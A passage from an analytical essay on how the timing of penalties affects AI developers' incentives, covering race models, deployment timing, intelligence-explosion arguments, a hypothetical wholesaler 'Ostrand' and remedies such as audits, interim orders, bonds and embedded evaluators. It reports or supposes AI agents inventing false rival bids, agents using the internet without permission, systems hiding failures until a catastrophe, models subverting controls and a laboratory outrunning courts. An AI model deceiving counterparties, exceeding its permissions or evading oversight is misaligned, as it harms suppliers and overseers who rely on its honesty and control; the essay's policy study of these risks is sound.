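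How fast a deployer can escape also affects how much it cares about being caught on the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race between two AI developers, in which whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1, finishing in W rounds. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, finishing in W/s rounds. In each round, the two also share a market income b in proportion to their speeds.

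With probability p_r, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. In each round, someone may also discover its unsafe conduct, with probability p_fo, and the developer then earns nothing from the market that round.

In a short race, the prize is so large compared with b and c that both can be ignored. The table shows roughly what a developer earns per round on average.

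| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r)sB/W | (1 − p_r)sB/2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/2W, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

But developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more. Safety tends to spread only if its earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to more than those of unsafe development. That requires 1/2 > (3/2)(1 − p_r)s, or

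p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. At a disaster risk of 0.6, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over because a safe developer loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival. In a short race, a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move doesn't change this. With more than two developers, unsafe development takes over across a wider range of risks where safety would be better, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the safe ones.

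Han and colleagues count only the developers' earnings. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the developers but may still be terrible for everyone else.

Discovery would barely reduce an unsafe developer's earnings in the short race. In one of their examples, W is 100, B is 10,000 and b is 4. Ignoring the risk of disaster, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, so it would lose less than 2 percent of its earnings if it were discovered every round. If the race instead lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 per round, and the developer would lose more than 99 percent.

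The model assumes a very weak penalty, so it doesn't follow that enforcement can't work in a short race. A developer caught in one round loses that round's market income but keeps its speed and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which the developer loses its market income in all later rounds, but this makes no difference in a short race either, because the prize is still available.

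Suppose instead that discovery disqualifies the unsafe developer, which affects its earnings just as a disaster would. At 1.5 times the normal speed, the developer needs about 67 rounds to finish. Even with no risk of disaster, safety would prevail if the developer had less than a 22 percent chance of finishing, and a 2.3 percent chance of discovery in each round is enough to ensure this. If disqualification takes effect 50 rounds after discovery, only discoveries in the first 17 rounds or so count, and the chance per round has to be about 9 percent. If the delay is 67 rounds, no chance of discovery is high enough. A strong penalty can therefore work in a short race, but only if it passes the timeliness test.

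Real competitors also differ in how many rivals they face. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common than when everyone had the same number of rivals. The AI industry has a few very prominent companies, so the original model may overestimate how common unsafe development is there. But both papers are theoretical and don't test their predictions on real companies.

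### Rushing and waiting

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when companies deploy AI systems rather than how fast they develop them. In their model, two companies each choose whether to deploy a system now or test it privately and decide later. A company that deploys first gets a larger market share. An unsafe system may cause a catastrophe, but the company that deployed it pays for only part of the harm.

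If moving first is valuable enough, both companies may deploy early even though their combined profit would be higher if they waited. This is more likely if their systems are similar, because then both systems are more likely to be safe at the same time, and a company that waits can't count on its rival's system failing. Sometimes each company rushes only because it expects the other to.

Companies can also wait too long. If private testing reveals little, each company may wait for the other to try its system on the public. Fewer companies then deploy early than would maximize their joint profit, so a company that holds back may gain when the other defects and deploys early. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, companies in the model go from rushing to waiting too much, and finally to a point where they are right not to deploy early at all.

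Choi and colleagues assume that early deployment quickly reveals whether a system is safe, and that a company always withdraws an unsafe one in time to prevent further harm. If an early failure stayed hidden for years, the waiting company would learn little and the company that deployed early would keep its larger share for longer, so rushing would probably be more attractive than in the model.

### Decisive strategic advantage

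One reason Choi and colleagues give for a first-mover advantage is that a laboratory with better AI models can use them to develop the next ones faster. Some writers think this could give a company or a state a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it escape any penalty.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the outcome depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, one project could finish it before the next begins, and a head start of a few months could be decisive. If it takes decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

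*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme view, in which automated research makes every gap grow faster and faster, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, it is fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within years, and AI's total research capability would then keep growing by many orders of magnitude.

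Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and well-known critics of the industry. They point out that checks on power, such as those between companies and governments, work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others. AI systems that do research would build better versions of themselves, and estimates from three fields of AI research suggest that this could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If those estimates held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

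This would widen a lead. Suppose the leader's pace rises tenfold over 18 months at a steady percentage rate, and a rival goes through the same acceleration six months later. The rival starts half a year of progress behind and, by the end of the leader's 18 months, is about three and a half years behind, measured at today's pace.

But the rival is still only six months behind in calendar time. If the acceleration eventually slows, the rival will close most of the gap. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses its temporary superiority to stop the rival, or if the rival lacks something the leader has, such as enough computing power. A laboratory that wanted to defy a government would also need data centers and electricity, which the government could cut off. Chan and colleagues describe the possible effects as uncertain, and add that the spread of AI capabilities to other companies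 and states could help preserve checks on power.

### Whether automated research sustains itself

The argument needs a feedback loop strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong it would have to be. In the paper's calibration, a 1 percent improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.065 points. If each point increased a company's effective research effort by 15 percent, the improvement would add about 1 percent to that effort. That would produce roughly another 1 percent improvement in efficiency, so the loop would just sustain itself.

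Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, and assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true rate even further below the threshold.

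The 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the current rate is probably higher. Anthropic employees later told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that model scored 21 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average would be almost 13 percent per point. Both figures are self-reported.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency over time, which is a return of about 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If both papers define the return the same way, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 percent, and the lower end is below the 9 percent estimate. So the finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining could be wrong even if the productivity figure is right.

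Two of the authors had already called the calibration very loose in a July note published by METR, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The main disagreement is over what will happen next. Research could run short of good data or computing power for experiments, and some tasks may stay hard to automate. Progress may speed up only in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A company with a large lead in those fields could be very dangerous to its competitors' computer networks without being able to overpower a government.

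The best evidence so far against a lasting lead is that rivals have usually caught up within months. But that record comes from companies that sold access to their best models. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals much less to learn from, and a six-month lag would matter far more if progress were ten times as fast.

### Ostrand as a wholesaler and as a laboratory

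How late a penalty can come and still deter Ostrand, the wholesaler, depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent runs until the court order, half of its extra profit came from false bids, and the court awards the suppliers their losses plus punitive damages at the usual limit of nine times those losses. If Ostrand has a 30 percent chance of paying, the award needed to deter it after three years is $11.4 billion, and the largest likely award is $12.5 billion. After eight years, the award needed is $36 billion, but the largest likely award is $25 billion. The two amounts are equal at about four years, and after that the largest likely award is too small to deter Ostrand.

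If Ostrand's weakest supplier would close after two years, a court has only two years to save that supplier. But a court can probably still enforce a ruling against Ostrand after 15 years, because its warehouses and customers stay where they are. The main exception is the high-growth case, where Ostrand would have half the market after about 12 years if it started with a tenth. A government might then hesitate to impose a penalty that could close Ostrand.

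Suppose Ostrand is a leading AI laboratory that has removed the limits on its research agents. In the fast case, it is beyond the reach of the courts in three years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, about a year and a half from now. They give another year and a half for a tenfold increase in pace after full automation. The three-year total is close to the shortest time these sources could support, and is not a forecast, because automating months-long projects isn't full automation and fast research doesn't by itself defeat a government.

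The ten years in the slow case is an assumption. In the last case, the laboratory's lead keeps fading as rivals copy it, so the courts can always reach the laboratory. The table applies the same court lags to both versions of Ostrand and leaves out the few days Ostrand needs to comply.

| Ostrand's business | What the penalty has to do | Time available | Order after 3 years | Order after 8 years | Order after 15 years |
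|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Deter its managers | About 4 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Wholesaler | Save the weakest supplier | 2 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Wholesaler | Bind the company | No limit | In time | In time | In time |
| Laboratory, fast case | Bind the company | 3 years | Just too late | Too late | Too late |
| Laboratory, slow case | Bind the company | 10 years | In time | In time | Too late |
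| Laboratory whose lead fades | Bind the company | No limit | In time | In time | In time |

In each column, a new law would arrive a year earlier than the order, so in the short case it would come just in time to bind the laboratory in the fast case.

### What would change the verdict

After eight years, the largest likely award falls short of deterring the wholesaler by a fairly small margin, and several changes could reverse that result. The award would be enough if Ostrand had a 43 percent chance of paying instead of 30 percent, if its money earned less than 8 percent a year instead of 15, or if the suppliers could trace 72 percent of the extra profit to false bids instead of half. Earlier detection alone wouldn't be enough, because a five-year lawsuit would exceed the four-year limit even if a supplier discovered the first false bid immediately. But if the lawsuit took less than a year,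 the award would come within the limit despite the three-year detection lag.

For the laboratory, the time available matters more than any of these. Known agent incidents in 2026 took between 10 days and 11 months to come to light. With those detection lags, a final order would take between about two and nine years. The shortest lawsuit would end in time even in the fast case, and all of them would end in time in the slow case. But a five-year lawsuit would end too late in the fast case, even with immediate detection. If the laboratory removed the limits only after its research was fully automated, it would need only a year and a half, and even a two-year lawsuit would end too late.

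A regulator would therefore benefit most from knowing whether better models increase the laboratory's research effort enough to sustain an acceleration. In the wholesaler's case, ordinary accounts and a faster court would help the regulator more.

A laboratory might also misjudge how long it needs to get beyond the reach of the courts. If its managers expect this to take three years, they have little reason to fear a fine due in eight, even if they turn out to be wrong and have to pay it.

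## Making penalties arrive sooner

If Ostrand's managers expect to pay a penalty in year eight, the regulator has to consider its timing as much as its size. Some remedies shorten the detection lag or the litigation lag. Others put the company's permit, money or growth at risk before a court rules. All of them have drawbacks, some of which fall on careful companies.

### Permission before deployment

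A regulator can take away a company's operating permit without winning a lawsuit first. The company then has no reason to drag out the dispute, because it can't operate until the dispute ends.

California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, within weeks of a crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. Twenty-two days later, the state suspended the permits immediately and indefinitely, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department had concluded that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It had already halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 in August, after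 a collision with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

The fines came later and were tiny compared with GM's spending on Cruise. Carrier Management (2024) reports that California's utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) reports that Cruise agreed in November 2024 to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* (IoT World Today).

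Losing the permits hurt much more. Fortune (2023) reports that the suspension shut down a service that GM had expected to bring in $1 billion of revenue by 2025, and that Cruise's chief executive resigned. When GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, not the suspension (GM, 2024). Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion in four years, so GM might have given up even without the suspension. But the suspension probably helped Cruise's rival Waymo get ahead. Waymo was expanding into more cities by then, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

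A company that can lose its permit also has a strong reason to hide failures. Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and NHTSA discovered the omission only when it watched a video it had requested. Permits are also expensive to administer and delay careful companies along with reckless ones. A regulator could plausibly license a handful of leading AI laboratories, but not every wholesaler with a pricing agent.

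### Faster discovery

Reporting deadlines limit how long a developer can keep a known failure to itself.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
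| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so they can't shorten the time the developer takes to notice. In the Medicare case, the agency that ran the portal learned of the breach after 12 weeks. If OpenAI had told the agency within five days of finding the breach, the agency would still have waited more than eight weeks.

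The penalties for missing a deadline are also small. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in as revenue about every 13 minutes. A company can also meet a deadline with a report that leaves out the worst part of the incident, as the Cruise case shows.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, could help it notice failures sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give such evaluators access like an employee's.

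Anthropic has gone further in keeping that promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members and can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

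OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

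Critics think OpenAI's program falls well short of its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI hasn't given them the access it promised.

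The missing access could matter a great deal. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. An outsider who could read the team's messages might have raised the alarm in May, but might easily have missed the problem if allowed to speak only to approved colleagues.

Nobody has yet shown that embedded evaluators find failures sooner, because the programs are too new. The programs also depend on the goodwill of the companies being examined. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access.

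Ostrand would need a simpler check. Suppose an auditor picks n negotiations at random each quarter and asks for proof of every rival bid the agent cited. If a share f of the negotiations contains a false bid, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A sample of 60 negotiations has a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a false bid if one negotiation in 20 contains one, but only a 45 percent chance if one in 100 does. The check also requires Ostrand to record where each bid came from. A dishonest agent could falsify that record, so the auditor should phone some of the rivals to confirm their bids.

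### Faster courts

A preliminary injunction is a court order that binds a company while the case is going on. In US federal courts, the plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. Most of Ostrand's suppliers would struggle to show irreparable harm, because money can make up for underpayment. A supplier on the verge of closing would have a better case.

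Government plaintiffs often face an easier test. When the FTC asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction, it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. The judge weighs the two sides' interests and the agency's chance of winning. In California, if a public authority shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

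The European Commission can itself order interim measures in urgent competition cases if there is an apparent violation and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In October 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms, less than four months after opening a formal investigation. This was the first such order in 18 years. National authorities can also order such measures. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about five months after it began investigating.

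Courts and regulators can act within months, but they rarely do, because they have little evidence early in a case and a mistaken order can ruin a lawful business. Federal courts therefore usually make private plaintiffs post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

If the suppliers won an injunction, Ostrand would have to restore the bounds but could still invest the money it had already made, because federal courts generally can't freeze a company's assets just to make sure it can pay ordinary damages later.

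### Money set aside first

A legislature can require a company to post a bond before deploying an agent. The company deposits money, or pays a guarantor to promise it, and the money goes to the victims if the company harms them and can't or won't pay. The bond also costs the company money from the first day, whether or not it has done anything wrong. If Ostrand had to deposit $1 billion at 4 percent interest instead of earning 15 percent on it, it would lose $110 million a year.

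Since 1977, US coal companies have had to provide bonds for the cost of restoring the land they mine. But some states accepted a large company's own promise to pay as its bond. When several of the biggest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, such promises backed roughly $2 billion of their obligations. An AI company's bond should therefore not consist of its own shares or its own promise to pay.

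Compulsory insurance also brings part of the penalty forward through the premium. If an insurer expects a 10 percent chance of a $500 million claim, it will charge more than $50 million, but it may lower the premium if the company keeps its agent bounded. US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion if an accident costs more than that.

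Insurers are divided about whether to cover AI agents. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from business liability policies. Specialist insurers, by contrast, have begun offering coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, offers up to $50 million of coverage to companies whose agents pass its tests. That would be ample for a small company but too little to make much difference to Ostrand.

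Insurance also tends to exclude deliberate wrongdoing. California bars insurers from covering a willful act by the insured. Courts would have to decide whether a lie an agent invented counts as Ostrand's willful act. If it does, the insurer would pay the suppliers nothing, so a bond would protect them better.

Compulsory insurance gives insurers a lot of power over who can operate. If no insurer will cover an agent, the requirement effectively bans it. If insurers sell coverage without checking how a company controls its agent, the company may take less care than it did before.

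### Penalties before the worst harm

Some harms would be so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge companies for such risks in advance by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same danger.

Suppose an AI system has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, and C is the part of the damage that the company could never pay. If the courts expect n smaller cases to reveal the same danger, the extra damages in each should be

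qC / n

If q is one in 10,000, C is $1 trillion and n is five, each case should carry an extra $20 million. The company would then pay $100 million on average, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe, and would have a reason to reduce the risk while it is still in business. The Hugging Face attack would fit Weil's proposal if it shows that the same failures could do much greater damage. Weil would also make developers pay for certain harms even if they took reasonable care, and require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities.

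One objection is that nobody knows q. Experts' estimates differ enormously, and a tenfold error in q changes the damages tenfold. Any safety rule also depends on some estimate of the risk, even if the regulator never writes it down, but a regulator can consult specialists for a year, while a jury has to choose between the two sides' witnesses.

US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would allow them without either. If the victim in a smaller case lost $1 million, the extra $20 million would be far above the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times the loss. The Court has also ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. The proposal probably couldn't work fully without new legislation, and even that might not overcome the constitutional limits.

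The proposal also depends on smaller failures happening before a catastrophe. If a system hides its failures until it causes a catastrophe, as in Christiano's stories, there will be no earlier case in which to charge the company. Even if there is an earlier case, the company doesn't pay until the litigation ends, and it has a strong reason to settle quietly.

### Penalties that follow the gains

Disgorgement takes away the gain, but a court has to calculate the gain first. An order to delete a model avoids this calculation. In 2021, the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022, it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models trained on children's data.

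A deletion order takes away a gain that fines often leave in place, since a company can keep using a model long after it pays a fine. An equivalent order would require Ostrand to delete its agent's records of the lowest price each supplier will accept. But Ostrand would still have the profits it had made with those records, and its staff might remember some of the prices. Deletion can also destroy something useful to the public, and it doesn't remove copies that have already spread.

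The Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, directly limited Wells Fargo's growth. To meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management. The cap lasted until June 2025.

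JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion in assets between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo didn't grow. JPMorgan had other advantages, so the cap on Wells Fargo's assets doesn't explain the whole difference. But the cap cost Wells Fargo more each year its rivals grew, and the bank could end it only by fixing its problems. Delay therefore didn't help the bank the way it often helps a defendant in a lawsuit.

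The cap came late, more than four years after reporters exposed the sales practices. It could also hurt customers. The Federal Reserve relaxed it in 2020 so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve already supervised Wells Fargo and could measure its assets. But no US regulator has similar power over an AI laboratory, and a legislature would have to decide whether to cap its computing power, customers or revenue. For Ostrand, a cap on its share of each supplier's sales would be fairly easy to measure.

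### The case against haste

Faster penalties can also do harm. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that regulators may learn about AI's harms only when people use it, so delaying its use also delays that learning.

His model has two periods. Full use of a technology brings society a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If society uses it fully in the first period, it learns for certain whether the technology is harmful and can stop before the second. If δ is the weight society gives to the second period, the expected value of starting now is

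b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but a plus follows from its own expression for the expected value.

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. If society couldn't learn, it should use the technology only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If it can learn and stop, it should accept a chance of up to 39 percent. But if it can't reverse its decision, it should use the technology fully in the first period only if the chance is below about 15 percent.

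Gans contrasts this with work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that society learns about harms over time even if nobody uses the technology. That assumption favors waiting when adoption is hard to reverse. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and buildings but may miss harms that depend on how people respond to a technology.

The argument for speed depends heavily on how quickly harms come to light. In the example, starting now is worthwhile at a 35 percent chance of harm. But if discovery is uncertain, society does better to wait unless a harm has at least an 80 percent chance of coming to light in the first period. At a 5 percent chance of discovery per month, reaching 80 percent takes about 32 months. Regulators who want to learn from early use therefore have to actively look for harms. Ostrand could easily restore its agent's bounds, but it couldn't bring back a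 supplier that had closed.

There is also some evidence that the threat of liability discourages innovation. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. The fall doesn't show how many of the lost inventions would have been safe.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to the race between safe and unsafe developers. A safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival or to speed up another safe developer. At some levels of disaster risk, unsafe development takes over even though both developers would earn more if both were safe. At those levels, punishment usually reduces unsafe development more than rewards do.

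Developers are better off taking the risk when it is lower. Punishment that sets the punisher back little but slows the offender a lot suppresses this beneficial risk-taking too, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend strong sanctions when people know early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft, and rewards when they don't know.

A year later, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed a way around that uncertainty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two developers can agree in advance to be safe, and a developer is punished only if it breaks the agreement. One that refuses to sign can take risks freely, but it gains no advantage over the most successful safe strategy, which responds by taking risks too. In the model, this preserves risk-taking where it is beneficial and reduces it where both developers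 would prefer safety. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing. However, if punishment harms the punisher as much as the offender, some developers sign and then cheat.

Neither paper includes harm to outsiders. Ostrand's suppliers might need what counts as over-regulation in the model, and they would suffer even more if a second wholesaler responded to Ostrand by removing its own bounds. Ostrand could also refuse to sign.

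A public promise can work as a commitment of this kind if a court will enforce it. The White House accord on AI safety is legally unenforceable, but California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own assurances about safe testing. If the state wins, it will have punished a broken promise without new legislation. Other companies may respond by promising less.

### Recognizing errors in either direction

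A regulator can't judge its penalties by the number of known harms alone. If nobody has reported a harm, the penalties may be working, the agents may never have been dangerous, or the harms may still be hidden. Other signs are more useful, though each has an innocent explanation.

| What the regulator sees | Possible error | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies give up uses that turn out to be safe in other countries | Penalties are too harsh | Customers there may want different products |
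| Careful companies can't get permits or insurance | Penalties are too harsh | The regulator may be short of staff, or insurers may lack data |
| Restrained companies remove their agents' bounds | Penalties are too weak or too slow | Better models may have made the bounds unnecessary |
| Outsiders reveal most failures | Discovery is too slow | Outsiders may be reporting minor cases that companies needn't report |
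| A company pays and then repeats the conduct | Penalties are too weak | The company may have tried to stop and failed |

The regulator can test some of these explanations. It could let randomly selected companies use less restricted agents, with bonds and regular audits, and compare them with the rest after two or three years. Six months would be too soon to find most hidden harms. If the less restricted companies do well and the audits find nothing, the rules are probably too strict. The test should exclude uses that could cause irreversible harm, because the test itself would cause some of that harm.

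### Two remedies for Ostrand

In Ostrand's middle case, discovery takes three years and the lawsuit another five. Suppose a legislature introduces two remedies:

1. Outside auditors check a sample of Ostrand's negotiations and discover the false bids after one year.
2. Six months after discovery, the regulator can get an interim order that restores the agent's bounds and moves the disputed half of the gains into a court account. The money there earns 4 percent a year instead of 15.

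Audits should also make it more likely that Ostrand pays at all. Its 30 percent chance of paying could be the product of a 60 percent chance of discovery and a 50 percent chance of payment if discovered. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 90 percent, the chance of paying rises to 45 percent. The other assumptions stay the same, including that the weakest supplier closes after two years.

| Remedies | Agent stops after | Final order after | Award needed to deter | Largest likely award | Deters Ostrand? | Saves the weakest supplier? |
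|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 years | 8 years | $36 billion | $25 billion | No | No |
| Audits only | 6 years | 6 years | $16 billion | $20 billion | Yes | No |
| Interim order only | 3.5 years | 8 years | $20 billion | $14 billion | No | No |
| Both | 1.5 years | 6 years | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The interim order doesn't deter Ostrand by itself. It ends the conduct sooner, but this also reduces the suppliers' losses and therefore the award, and Ostrand continues to earn 15 percent on the half of the gains it keeps. Audits alone would deter Ostrand, but if it went ahead anyway, the weakest supplier would close long before the final order.

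The result depends on the higher chance of paying, which has to be above 36 percent with both remedies. If audits made discovery earlier but no more likely, the award needed would be $9.0 billion, and Ostrand would still gain on average.

The interim order could also be a mistake. If the agent didn't lie and earned its extra $1 billion a year through better forecasts, restoring the bounds from month 18 until the end of year six would cost Ostrand about $4.5 billion in lawful profit. A court should look at the auditors' evidence before it issues the order, and review the order if later audits find nothing.

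An interim order could restore the limits on Ostrand the laboratory's research agents before it was too late. If embedded evaluators discovered within a month that the laboratory had removed the limits, and a court restored them six months later, the response would take seven months, well within the three years available in the fast case. It would still be in time if the laboratory removed the limits after fully automating its research, when only a year and a half would be available. But the evaluators would have to see how the laboratory uses its models internally and be free to tell the regulator, and OpenAI's current assessors can't read its Slack messages.
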